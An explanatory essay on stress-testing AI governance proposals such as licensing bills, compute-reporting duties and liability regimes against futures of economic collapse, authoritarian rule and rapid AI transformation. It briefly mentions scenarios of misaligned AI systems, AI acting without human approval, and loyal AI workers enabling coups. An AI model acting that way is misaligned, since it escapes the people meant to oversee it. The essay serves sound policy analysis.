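# Stress-testing AI governance proposals against radically different futures

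## What it means to stress-test a governance proposal

Stress-testing a governance proposal means working out how a law, an agency or a treaty would perform if the economy, politics or technology around it changed radically. Planners already do this for flood defences and military forces. AI governance proposals have rarely been tested this way, and most assume that companies stay solvent, governments obey courts, and change comes slowly enough for institutions to keep up.

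The MONITOR Act, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff put forward in the US Senate in early December 2026, would require developers to get approval before they release a powerful AI model. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the testing of advanced models, and independent organisations would do the verification.

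In a stable democracy, the rule works roughly as its drafters would expect. A company trains a model, outside testers check whether it can, say, break into computer networks, and the regulator approves or refuses it. If the company thinks a refusal is unfounded, it can sue. It may well lose, but officials make their decisions knowing that they may have to defend their reasons before a judge.

In another scenario, the statute is unchanged but the government ignores its courts. The regulator delays an application from a company whose chief executive has criticised the president. The company sues and wins, but still does not get the approval, and it loses revenue every month while a friendlier rival sells. Eventually an official mentions that the application might move faster if the model answered certain political questions differently.

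Two think tanks from opposite sides of American politics have described this lever. The James Madison Institute, which favours limited government, argues that an administration standing between a lab and its revenue can extract concessions, which may start out serving the public and end as limits on speech. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. Both organisations are advocates and their examples are hypothetical, but they agree on the mechanism. The safeguards that the Center for American Progress wants (mandatory disclosure, judicial review, perhaps a congressional override) protect people only while the government complies with them.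 Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* confidently predicts that courts would immediately frustrate a permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. That may be right about the United States in 2026, but it depends as much on the government obeying the courts as on the law.

### Four kinds of proposal

Compute controls govern access to computing power, chiefly the specialised data-centre chips that companies use to train and run AI models. They apply to chipmakers, exporters, cloud providers and their customers. Some proposals instead set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above such a threshold to submit their models to the Department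 of Energy for testing before putting them on the market.

Under licensing, a frontier developer (a company that trains models among the most capable of the day) must get a government's permission before it trains or releases a model. Until an official acts, the developer can't go ahead.

Liability takes effect after an AI system has caused harm, largely through lawsuits that victims bring against the developer. The prospect of paying damages gives developers and their insurers a reason to take care. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

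International agreements bind states, which then have to bind their own companies. An agreement might limit what anyone may train, let inspectors into data centres, or oblige governments to share warnings. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Those tools would help make an agreement possible, but the request is some way short of a treaty text.

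Actual bills mix these kinds. The SAFE AI Act combines liability with government evaluators inside companies and a power to block releases, so if the courts collapsed, one part could fail while another still worked. A test therefore has to examine each mechanism separately.

### Planning without a forecast

A background future is a state of the economy, politics and technology that a proposal must operate in but does not bring about. The obeyed court and the ignored court belong to different background futures. Most proposals assume continuity, in which markets, courts, governments and the pace of change stay roughly as they are. The alternatives that matter most here are economic collapse, authoritarian consolidation and rapid AI-driven transformation. A depression that empties the enforcement agency's budget is part of the background. If a chip embargo spurs the target country to build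 its own chips, that is an effect of the embargo, which ordinary policy analysis covers. The distinction is not always clear, since a licensing power may itself help a government escape its checks.

Nobody can reliably predict which background future will arrive. Robert Lempert, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, uses the term deep uncertainty for situations in which decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how likely the alternative futures are or how actions lead to consequences. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but AI policymakers have no comparable record. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that expert estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Even people who agree on the date disagree about whether licensing or liability would reduce the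 danger.

The usual planning method, which Lempert calls "predict then act", works badly when possible futures differ radically. Planners predict future conditions, pick the best near-term decision for those conditions, and only then check how much the decision depends on them. Lempert reverses the order, so planners start with a proposed strategy, look for the conditions in which it does badly, revise it, and test it again. The idea goes back at least to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, which asks what actions today would be consistent with long-term interests rather than what the long-term future will bring. This work led to Robust Decision Making, a formal method that runs candidate strategies through large numbers of simulated futures.

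British pandemic planning shows how a forecast can be partly right and still leave a country poorly prepared. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and a pandemic did come, but it was COVID-19. The preparations had not allowed for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, and they worked poorly against it.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, distinguishes two results of relying on forecasts under deep uncertainty. One is overconfidence, as with influenza. The other is gridlock, where people cannot agree on a plan because they cannot agree on the assumptions. In AI policy, a legislator who expects transformative AI in three years and one who expects it in thirty will not agree on a forecast, and a bill that depends on their agreement will be delayed indefinitely. They can still ask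 together whether an approval rule would hold up under both timelines.

Governments have mostly not asked whether their AI policies would work in radically different futures. Mengesha and colleagues find that governments preparing for AI still rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, so it tends to miss the novel risks that advanced AI poses. Mengesha and colleagues instead pair a library of AI crises with a list of capabilities a government might need, such as shutting off a model's computing power. In their pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the resulting rankings as tentative. Their method also tests what a government can do in an emergency, which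 is narrower than testing whether a statute or treaty would still work if background conditions changed.

### Three ways to fail

A proposal stops working when nobody can apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that an approval gate binds only in proportion to the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, so CAISI needs the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. If CAISI lost half its engineers in a depression, applications would pile up until either releases stopped or officials began approving models without proper review.

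A stress test can also show where a policy lacks a workable way to reach a decision. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) checked 133 public documents from five Western Australian universities against 15 scenarios in which AI systems acted with increasing independence. Poudyal asked whether the documents gave an affected person a usable route to a decision, meaning someone with authority, criteria, a procedure and a way to appeal. They did in 16 of 25 cases where AI merely assisted a person, in 4 of 25 where a person delegated a task to it, and in none where it acted largely on its own. In all 50 cases with a gap in authority, the documents named someone responsible, but only in general terms and without adequate criteria or process for deciding. Poudyal coded every case alone and from public documents, so the figures describe the written rules and may understate what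 staff would manage in practice.

A proposal becomes irrelevant when officials apply it faithfully but it no longer addresses the danger. This could happen to a rule that covers only released models if companies kept their strongest models internal and used them to build the next ones. Every model on sale would be certified, but the regulator would never have seen the systems that could do the most harm. This is the hardest of the three failures to notice, because compliance reports keep arriving. The SAFE AI Act seems to have been drafted with this problem in mind, since it would have government evaluators test models before internal as well as external deployment. However, most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* warns that AI-accelerated research could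 make governance frameworks obsolete within months of their introduction.

A proposal is turned against its purpose when its mechanisms work but someone uses them to cause the harm they were meant to prevent, or for some other abuse. The approval rule under a lawless government is one example. The James Madison Institute offers a real case from China. In its account, a registration process for AI products became a licensing regime, and the government can now veto which products citizens may use and what content those products may produce. The institute campaigns against such powers, and its account reflects that. Some readers will also object that the Chinese government intended to control speech from the start, so the process was not turned against its purpose. The case still matters to anyone planning a similar register elsewhere, because it can take little to turn a register of products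 into a power to veto them.

Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. More staff and wider powers help an agency that cannot keep up, but they also make it more useful to a government that wants to punish its critics. Exempting a regulator from slow administrative procedure would let it match the pace of new models, but it would also remove steps that a court could later review. A designer who guards against one background future may therefore make the proposal worse in another, and a test that used only one alternative to continuity would miss this.

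### Neighbouring exercises

Several established practices resemble governance stress tests, including safety tests of AI models. Safety tests examine the model, such as whether it can help someone make a weapon or whether it deceives its users, while a governance stress test examines the rule. The results can differ. For example, a model may pass every test in the same year that the regulator loses the power to refuse the next model. Poudyal also makes this distinction, stating that the university study does not measure the actual safety of any AI system.

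The stress tests that supervisors run on banks are a closer comparison. A supervisor specifies a severe recession, with figures for unemployment and house prices, and estimates whether each bank's capital would stay above a required minimum. The threshold for failure is set in advance, and there are long records of how loans go bad. Governance proposals have no such agreed threshold. The bigger difference is that a bank test assumes a working supervisor, whereas a test of an AI law also has to examine the supervisor's budget, independence and legal authority. In this respect, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Stress-testing EU policies* offers a better comparison. It likens testing legislation to the way manufacturers stress products before selling them, and gives an internet shutdown as an example of an event for which EU law is unprepared.

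Sensitivity analysis comes at the end of predict-then-act. After settling on a best estimate, an analyst changes an input and measures how much the result changes. For the approval rule, the analyst might vary the average review time from 30 days to 90 and recalculate the cost to developers. This is useful, but the analyst still assumes that a regulator exists, that it carries out reviews, and that developers abide by the results. A stress test also considers futures in which those assumptions are false.

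People most often confuse stress-testing with forecasting, partly because both use scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027* as a forecast of how AI development might go. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains that the group's next scenario is instead meant to test its policy recommendations. The group believes that many proposals fail when someone tries to describe a plausible course of events in which they make the world better. Writing such a story is a useful exercise, but each story covers only one future, and writers tend to choose a future they already find likely.

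A stress test shows the conditions under which a proposal fails, but not how likely they are. Someone who puts the chance of a US government defying its courts at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent can both accept that licensing becomes dangerous under such a government. They will probably still disagree about how much to guard against it, and the test cannot settle that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that planners spend less time debating precise probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those for which nobody has prepared.

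Limiting the test to "plausible" futures still requires a judgement of likelihood. Without one, any proposal would fail, because a critic can always imagine a future bad enough to defeat it. Comparing a proposal with the alternatives gives some further protection against this. When the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a planned EU policy on standard-essential patents (patents a manufacturer must use to meet a technical standard), it ran five policy options and the baseline through scenarios of the EU's place in the world in 2040. AI proposals need the same comparison, because a licensing law that does badly in a depression may still do better there than no law would.

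## Choosing the futures to test against

Before testing a proposal against economic collapse, an analyst has to define the collapse by stating which figures would fall, how far, and for how long. Otherwise supporters and critics will picture different futures, and nobody will be able to tell whether any of them has begun. Most of the signs worth watching concern public revenue, the solvency of AI companies, whether governments obey judges, and how fast AI capabilities improve.

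### Economic collapse

Economic collapse is a deep, lasting fall in output, investment and public revenue. The clearest sign would be a drop in tax receipts that lasted several years, since those receipts pay for regulators and courts. A fall in share prices would not be enough. The bankruptcy of several AI companies would not be enough either, because the rest of the economy might carry on without them.

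AI investment is an obvious candidate for starting a collapse because there is so much of it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year. The analyst firm TrendForce forecasts that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will together spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

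Cloud companies have order books that run to 2028 but negative free cash flow, according to *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Their investment and running costs exceed the cash coming in, but they are still far from insolvency because a company with full order books can stop building. AI developers have less financial room. Ramzanali's *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, reports that OpenAI's own projections show negative cash flow until 2030.

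Ramzanali compares the investment in AI with the revenue it brings in. J.P. Morgan's analysts expect $5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over five years and estimate that the industry would need $650 billion a year in revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain estimates that it would need $2 trillion a year. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion and Anthropic's was $4 billion. By March 2026 each was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $19 billion a year. Revenue is growing quickly but is still far below either estimate.

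Ramzanali sees two possible outcomes if investors lose patience. In an AI-sector crash, companies halt construction, cut research and lay off staff, and the smaller firms that depend on them fail. The precedent is the dot-com bust, when the Nasdaq index lost 80 per cent of its value and about 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 new internet companies had disappeared by mid-2003. A recession followed, but regulators and courts kept working. In an economy-wide crash, the losses spread through private lenders, pension funds and insurers until banks stop lending to the rest of the economy. In the 2008 crisis, nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes. Even that crisis was milder than the depression a severe test would use, because the US government could still provide trillions of dollars in loans and guarantees.

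Whether a crash spreads seems to depend more on who holds the losses than on how large they are. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko calls the British railway mania of the 1840s the largest technology bubble in history relative to the economy. It did limited damage to the wider economy because investors lost their money but the major banks were untouched. The historian Margaret O'Mara compares today's interlocking investments with the American railway boom that ended in the panic of 1873 and a global depression. The biggest AI spenders have large cash reserves, which suggests a crash would be more like the one Odlyzko describes, but they and their partners are borrowing more. Ramzanali stresses the opaque debts and the chipmakers that invest in their own customers. Ramzanali wants sweeping reform of the industry and so has a reason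 to emphasise the 2008 financial crisis, but if outsiders cannot see who holds the debts, they cannot rule out a general crash.

A crash in the AI sector could badly damage AI governance even if AI kept advancing and good policy was still needed. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that the leading developers would survive a market fall, since investors have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing capacity. But policy experts would lose credibility, because they earned it by being right that AI would progress faster than expected, and a crash would look like proof that they had been wrong. Legislators could then dismiss safety bills as a product of the hype, and populists could more easily campaign for crude crackdowns.

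Leicht wrote this when GPT-5 was new, and the argument about policy is stronger than the one about progress. Committed money eventually runs out, and Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that AI data centres may be useful for only three to five years, so a long slump would outlast the equipment. Transformer also expects a crash to delay advanced AI if ordinary investors leave, although companies with cash could buy computing power very cheaply and speed up. A stress test can run the crash twice, once with progress continuing and once with it stalled, without having to settle which would happen.

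### Authoritarian consolidation

Authoritarian consolidation means that courts, the legislature, the press and elections no longer constrain the government of a state that matters for AI. The strongest sign is that officials do not comply with court rulings against them. Other signs are a legislature that no longer controls spending, censorship of critical journalists, and elections that the incumbent cannot lose.

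The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg collects experts' scores on these things for nearly every country. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses its data to count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74 per cent of the world's people living in the autocracies. It finds that 44 countries are becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that freedom declined in 54 countries and improved in 35. The share of people living in countries that Freedom House rates Free has fallen from 46 per cent to 21 per cent over two decades.

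Freedom House scores China 9 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, so authoritarian conditions already exist in one of the two leading AI powers. An international agreement that includes China would have to work under those conditions from its first day.

V-Dem and Freedom House differ sharply on the United States. V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the country fell by 24 per cent in a year, moving it from 20th place to 51st. Freedom House lowered its score by 3 points to 81 and still rates the country Free. The components of the V-Dem index are more useful for a stress test than either overall score. V-Dem's score for how far the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Judging by these figures, a licensing law that relied on judicial review would be more reliable than one that relied on Congress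 to override bad decisions. V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, so its 2025 election scores reflect the 2024 vote.

Some cases will be hard to classify. After the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, Trump insulted the justices and imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues regard this as circumventing the court, but a government lawyer could call it compliance because the new tariff has a different legal basis. Anyone using "the government defies its courts" as a sign of consolidation needs to decide beforehand whether such a case counts.

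Most established democracies have remained democratic. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 have kept that rating throughout. The other 11, about one in eight, lost it at some point in twenty years, which is too many for a planner to ignore.

An authoritarian government could also readily use many existing AI safety techniques. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) write that China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse to answer. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use the same techniques to stop models from explaining how to build bombs.

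### Rapid transformation

In a rapid transformation, AI changes capabilities, the economy or military power faster than governments can normally revise laws and agencies. Detecting one requires comparing these two speeds. The research group METR estimates the length of software tasks that leading models can complete about half the time. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that this length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which works out at a doubling about every three months. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. By that comparison, a rapid transformation has already begun in software. METR's measure covers only software tasks, however, and the wider economy may change much more slowly.

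In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. Its *What will our economic future look like?* treats every job as a bundle of tasks, taken from a US Department of Labor list. AI can help a person with a task, take it over, leave it unchanged, or create new tasks. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, how widely people use it, how much it does by itself, how much it raises productivity, and how long displaced workers need to find new jobs. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* gives the task shares and unemployment rates.

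| Scenario | Tasks that use AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Little effect | 59.4% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | 56.1% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32.4% | Nearly 12% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario is close to continuity, with an effect on the scale of the internet's. The extreme one is clearly a rapid transformation, with annual growth reaching 15 per cent. In it, 12 per cent of workers are jobless even though the economy is a third larger, so unemployment is a poor sign of economic collapse. Total pay is barely higher than it would be without AI, so a government that mainly taxes wages might collect little revenue from the growth, and its AI regulator could be underfunded even though the country is very rich.

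Anthropic's economists leave out recessions, financial turmoil, government responses, catastrophic risks and highly capable robots, so none of their three scenarios can include an investment crash. Among the outside economists who reviewed a draft, some considered the extreme case a thought experiment, others thought the modest case understated what the data already show, and more than one argued that AI could accelerate technological progress by more than the model allows. Some questioned whether the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Anthropic sells AI and benefits when people believe AI will be important, but it published these criticisms. One of its economists, Anton Korinek, expects the next year or two to show how quickly capabilities and adoption are moving. A separate economic shock could hide the early signs.

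### Building a set of scenarios

Anthropic's scenarios vary along one dimension, from less AI to more. A two-axis grid uses two. For example, an analyst might ask whether the state can pay its regulators and whether it obeys its courts. Combining the yes and no answers gives four futures: continuity (yes to both), a poor but lawful state, a rich but lawless one, and one that is poor and lawless.

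Adding questions soon produces too many futures to examine by hand. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gives two examples. Hua and Belfield, who studied EU competition law under different kinds of AI development, chose variables that allowed 486 combinations, so they assessed the variables one at a time. Kilian and colleagues chose 14 variables, which allowed more than 15 million combinations, and used experts' forecasts to reduce them to four scenarios. Assessing variables separately misses how they interact, and relying on forecasts brings back the predictions that scenarios were meant to replace. In Robust Decision Making, a computer generates the futures instead.

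In 2023 the British Government Office for Science identified five major uncertainties about AI and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. The team removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. These five scenarios appear in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), with names like "AI Disappoints" and "AI 'Wild West'". By 2026 AI had changed so much that the office rewrote all the underlying evidence and produced five new scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office does not say how likely each scenario is, and it notes that the real future may mix elements of several.

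This set has a serious gap for testing governance. Its six uncertainties are now capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. None of them covers whether the government can pay its officials or obeys its judges. A civil servant could test a licensing bill against all five scenarios and learn how well it works with fast or slow AI, without considering what happens if ministers ignore a court order.

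Narrative scenarios describe a sequence of events, which makes it easier to see how one development leads to another. The Centre for Future Generations has published ten, all of which show rapid transformation, whatever AI capabilities they assume. It considers futures without disruption unlikely. That may be right, but a planner who used only those ten would never test an expensive new regulator against an industry that had stopped advancing. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* offers four trajectories, including a slowdown.

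Broad labels such as "cyberattack" or "economic collapse" can also cover very different scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues divided AI crises into four classes: loss of control, power concentration, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm and whether the AI acted without human approval. They counted how many government capabilities each crisis made indispensable. Some loss-of-control crises needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, while biological ones needed few. Yet crises within a class differed about as much as the classes differed from each other. With so few ratings the finding is tentative, but it is a good reason to distrust a test that includes only one depression and one dictatorship. A depression in which AI progress stops may call for different policies from one in which it continues.

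### Futures that arrive together

The three futures could also happen together, and one could cause another. A crash might ruin enough people to bring an authoritarian to power. Leicht's prediction about populism lends this some support, although it concerns crude regulation, not dictatorship. A transformation might bring an authoritarian to power more directly. Centre for Future Generations warns that a government with AI workers built to be loyal to one person or group might not need the cooperation of thousands of officials and soldiers, which could make coups possible even in established democracies.

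An economic crisis can also strengthen democracy. In Sri Lanka, economic crisis and mass protests drove President Gotabaya Rajapaksa from office in 2022. Voters later elected a president from outside the traditional parties, and by 2025 the country had its highest democracy score ever, according to Nord and colleagues. O'Mara credits the Great Depression with prompting lasting financial regulation in the United States. A test should therefore include both a crash that leads to authoritarian rule and one that leads to reform.

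Combinations of futures need their own tests because a proposal may survive each future separately and still fail when two coincide. Under the approval rule, for example, a developer in a depression with working courts might wait longer for a decision but could still challenge it. Under a lawless government in good economic times, a rich developer could hold out for a while or take its business abroad. If the depression and the lawless government coincide, a nearly bankrupt developer waiting for a government rescue can do neither and will probably agree to whatever officials ask.

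A remedy's effects can also depend on the future in which it is used. Ramzanali proposes that after a crash, Congress should turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and keep funding AI research for public purposes. Under a lawful government, this might preserve useful research that companies had dropped. If the crash also brought an authoritarian to power, the new government would inherit a large supply of state-controlled computing power.

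Three futures that may or may not occur make only eight combinations, including the one where none occurs, so an analyst can examine them all, at least briefly. The order of events adds more cases, and it makes sense to concentrate on sequences with a clear cause, such as a crash that leaves companies dependent on the state before the government turns on its critics.

### Can anyone invent a future that sinks a rival's proposal?

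An opponent of licensing can get the result they want by testing it only against a dictatorship, and an opponent of liability can do the same by testing it only against a depression in which every developer is bankrupt. The choice of futures can bias a test even when nobody intends it to. Twelve of the 15 planning scenarios that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency used in the 2000s concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats.

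Mengesha and colleagues propose declaring the axes in advance and then filling in every combination, including those that are awkward for the analyst's own side. Someone who chose state revenue and obedience to courts as axes would have to test licensing in a poor but lawful state as well as in a rich dictatorship. This makes it harder to select only favorable futures, but a determined advocate can still choose convenient axes. Mengesha and colleagues concede that another team would have defined a different space of futures.

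Selecting futures by plausibility and consequence limits the choice further. A plausible future needs a credible route from the present, with steps that have a precedent or follow a current trend. A sector crash has a precedent in the dot-com bust, a depression in the panic of 1873, and democratic decline in the countries that lost Freedom House's top rating. The extreme version of rapid transformation has no precedent, so strictly requiring one would exclude a future that many people consider the most important. Its plausibility has to be argued from trends such as METR's, and people will disagree about how far to extend them.

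A future is consequential if it would change which proposal a government should choose. An asteroid strike that destroyed every data centre would make compute controls, licensing and liability all ineffective, so it doesn't help compare them. A depression is more informative, because it could leave developers too poor to pay damages under a liability regime while leaving a prohibition in force.

Supporters and opponents could each nominate futures, provided that every proposal was tested against all of them. The mix of futures would still affect any total score. Mengesha and colleagues point out that if nobody assigns weights to the futures, the mix sets them implicitly. For example, a set with three dictatorships and one depression counts dictatorship three times. It is safer to report a proposal's results for each future separately.

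## Finding the assumptions a proposal depends on

An analyst can also start from the proposal, list its assumptions, and ask what would happen if each one were false. This method produces futures that are relevant to the proposal from the outset. It also gives an advocate less room to pick convenient futures, although whoever writes the list can still leave out inconvenient assumptions.

### Assumption-Based Planning

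James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which around 1990 was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating from trends when the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps for testing an existing plan.

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions, the assertions about the future that underlie it. The 1993 report calls an assumption "important" if the plan would have to change substantially should it fail. Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, changed the term to "load-bearing". Whether an assumption is true doesn't matter at this stage, because planners often mistake their firmest judgements for facts. The Army's doctrine assumed, for example, that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces. The Army had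 spent a lot of money preparing for this, but its doctrine would have been the same if it had fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was load-bearing, because the doctrine would have been in serious trouble without them.

Planners state some assumptions openly. An analyst has to infer the rest from interviews, speeches and especially the choices in the plan. If an army stresses attack over defence, for example, the analyst can ask what it assumes about the world. A promise of excellent soldiers reveals little, because any army would make it. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the doctrine, eight of them unstated. Among the examples they published, only the unstated ones seemed to be load-bearing.

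People sometimes deliberately leave an assumption unstated. The Army's planners did not write that there would still be a separate army in fifteen years, though their doctrine depended on it. Officials drafting an AI licensing bill would be similarly reluctant to write that it depends on the president obeying the courts. Dewar and colleagues recommend reviewing such assumptions from time to time, in private if necessary.

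The second step is to find which load-bearing assumptions are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could make them fail within the period the plan covers. To stop experts from extrapolating, Dewar and colleagues told 16 of them to imagine waking up after thirty years asleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what the Army's job had become. People asked about things they thought might have changed, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, and their questions suggested events to test the assumptions against. Planners can shorten the list by dropping unlikely failures, but this is risky. The Army had long assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and few people would have guessed that the Soviet threat would disappear and make that assumption fail.

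In the third step, planners choose signposts, observable signs that an assumption is holding or failing. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. The oil company Shell, for example, was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners worried that a reforming Soviet government might flood Europe with cheap gas, so they listed politicians and economists who might lead such a reform. Mikhail Gorbachev was on the list, and in 1985 he made one of the listed economists his chief economic adviser. Most political signposts are less clear. Dewar and colleagues could find no single event that would show the US Army losing its role in keeping the peace abroad.

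The last two steps produce shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar gives the example of someone who plans to drive to a restaurant in an unreliable car. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour in advance whether their car is available is a hedging action. Hedging takes more work because the planner has to imagine in some detail a world in which the assumption has failed.

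Planners cannot take every such action immediately, so Dewar and colleagues offer a rule about timing. Planners can wait if they expect a warning that leaves enough time to act, or if the action would work quickly enough after the assumption fails. Otherwise they should consider acting now.

A hedge can also cause the failure it is meant to guard against. Dewar and colleagues compare this to facing a wild animal, where backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack that standing still and looking fierce may prevent.

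Ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 1,023 combinations, so Dewar and colleagues test each assumption separately and test a combination only when it would clearly have effects of its own. A depression under a lawless government is a good candidate for testing as a combination.

The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. In late 2000, analysts told a manufacturing company's head of planning that its plans seemed to depend on an endless economic boom. He was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar concedes that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented.

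The method also requires a plan that already reflects hard choices. Dewar and colleagues once applied it to a ranked list of everything the Army would buy with unlimited money, and learned almost nothing because the list covered nearly any future. Many statements of AI principles have the same problem. A bill with a budget, a threshold and a named agency is much easier to test.

### A duty to report large training runs

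Suppose a law requires companies to notify an agency 30 days before they start any training run above a compute threshold. They must state how much compute they will use and which safety tests they plan, but they don't need permission.

The law would still work if some of its assumptions turned out to be false. For example, its drafters probably expect companies to keep selling their best models to the public. If companies kept those models internal instead, they would still have to report the training runs, so the law would need little change. But a rule that requires approval before release does depend on that assumption.

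At least four others are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models need very large training runs | Researchers find far more efficient methods | Models trained below the threshold match recent leading ones | Few, short of restricting research | Add a duty based on what a model can do |
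| The agency can find unreported runs | Companies hide chips or spread training across small sites | Chip sales exceed the chips in known data centres | Keep a register of chip sales | Protect whistleblowers |
| Officials read the reports and respond | A depression cuts the agency's budget | Unread reports pile up | Fund the agency several years ahead | Arrange for another agency to take over |
| The government uses the reports lawfully | Authoritarian consolidation | Officials leak a critic's plans to a rival | Have an independent body audit access | Collect little and delete it early |

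People disagree sharply about how vulnerable the first assumption is. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) warns that an AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may later need only a university laboratory's hardware. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together, one reader thought that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If the second reader is right, the threshold will remain useful for much longer.

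The second assumption looks safer for now. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could require companies to declare, though his own plan depends on that estimate.

The timing rule has to be applied to each assumption separately. Budget cuts usually follow months of public argument, so an arrangement with another agency can probably wait. A company that finds a much more efficient training method may keep it secret, so there might be no warning, and a legislature could need years to amend the law. It would be better to include the second duty from the start. There may be plenty of warning before authoritarian consolidation, but officials who have begun to misuse the reports are unlikely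 to agree to collect fewer of them, so the limits also have to be in the original law.

One of these hedges could backfire in the way Dewar and colleagues describe. If the legislature announces that a second agency is ready to read the reports, a finance ministry looking for savings may decide it can close the first.

The table could also support a more flexible law, in which a planned change would begin when a signpost reached a stated value, called a trigger.

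### Scenario scrutiny

A list of assumptions does not show how companies and governments would react to a policy. The AI Futures Project has a test, called scenario scrutiny, that is meant to bring out those reactions. The writer tells a story in which the policy helps, and has to keep asking what happens next. The policy is part of this story from the beginning, whereas the Government Office for Science leaves UK government action out of its scenarios so that officials can test many policies against them.

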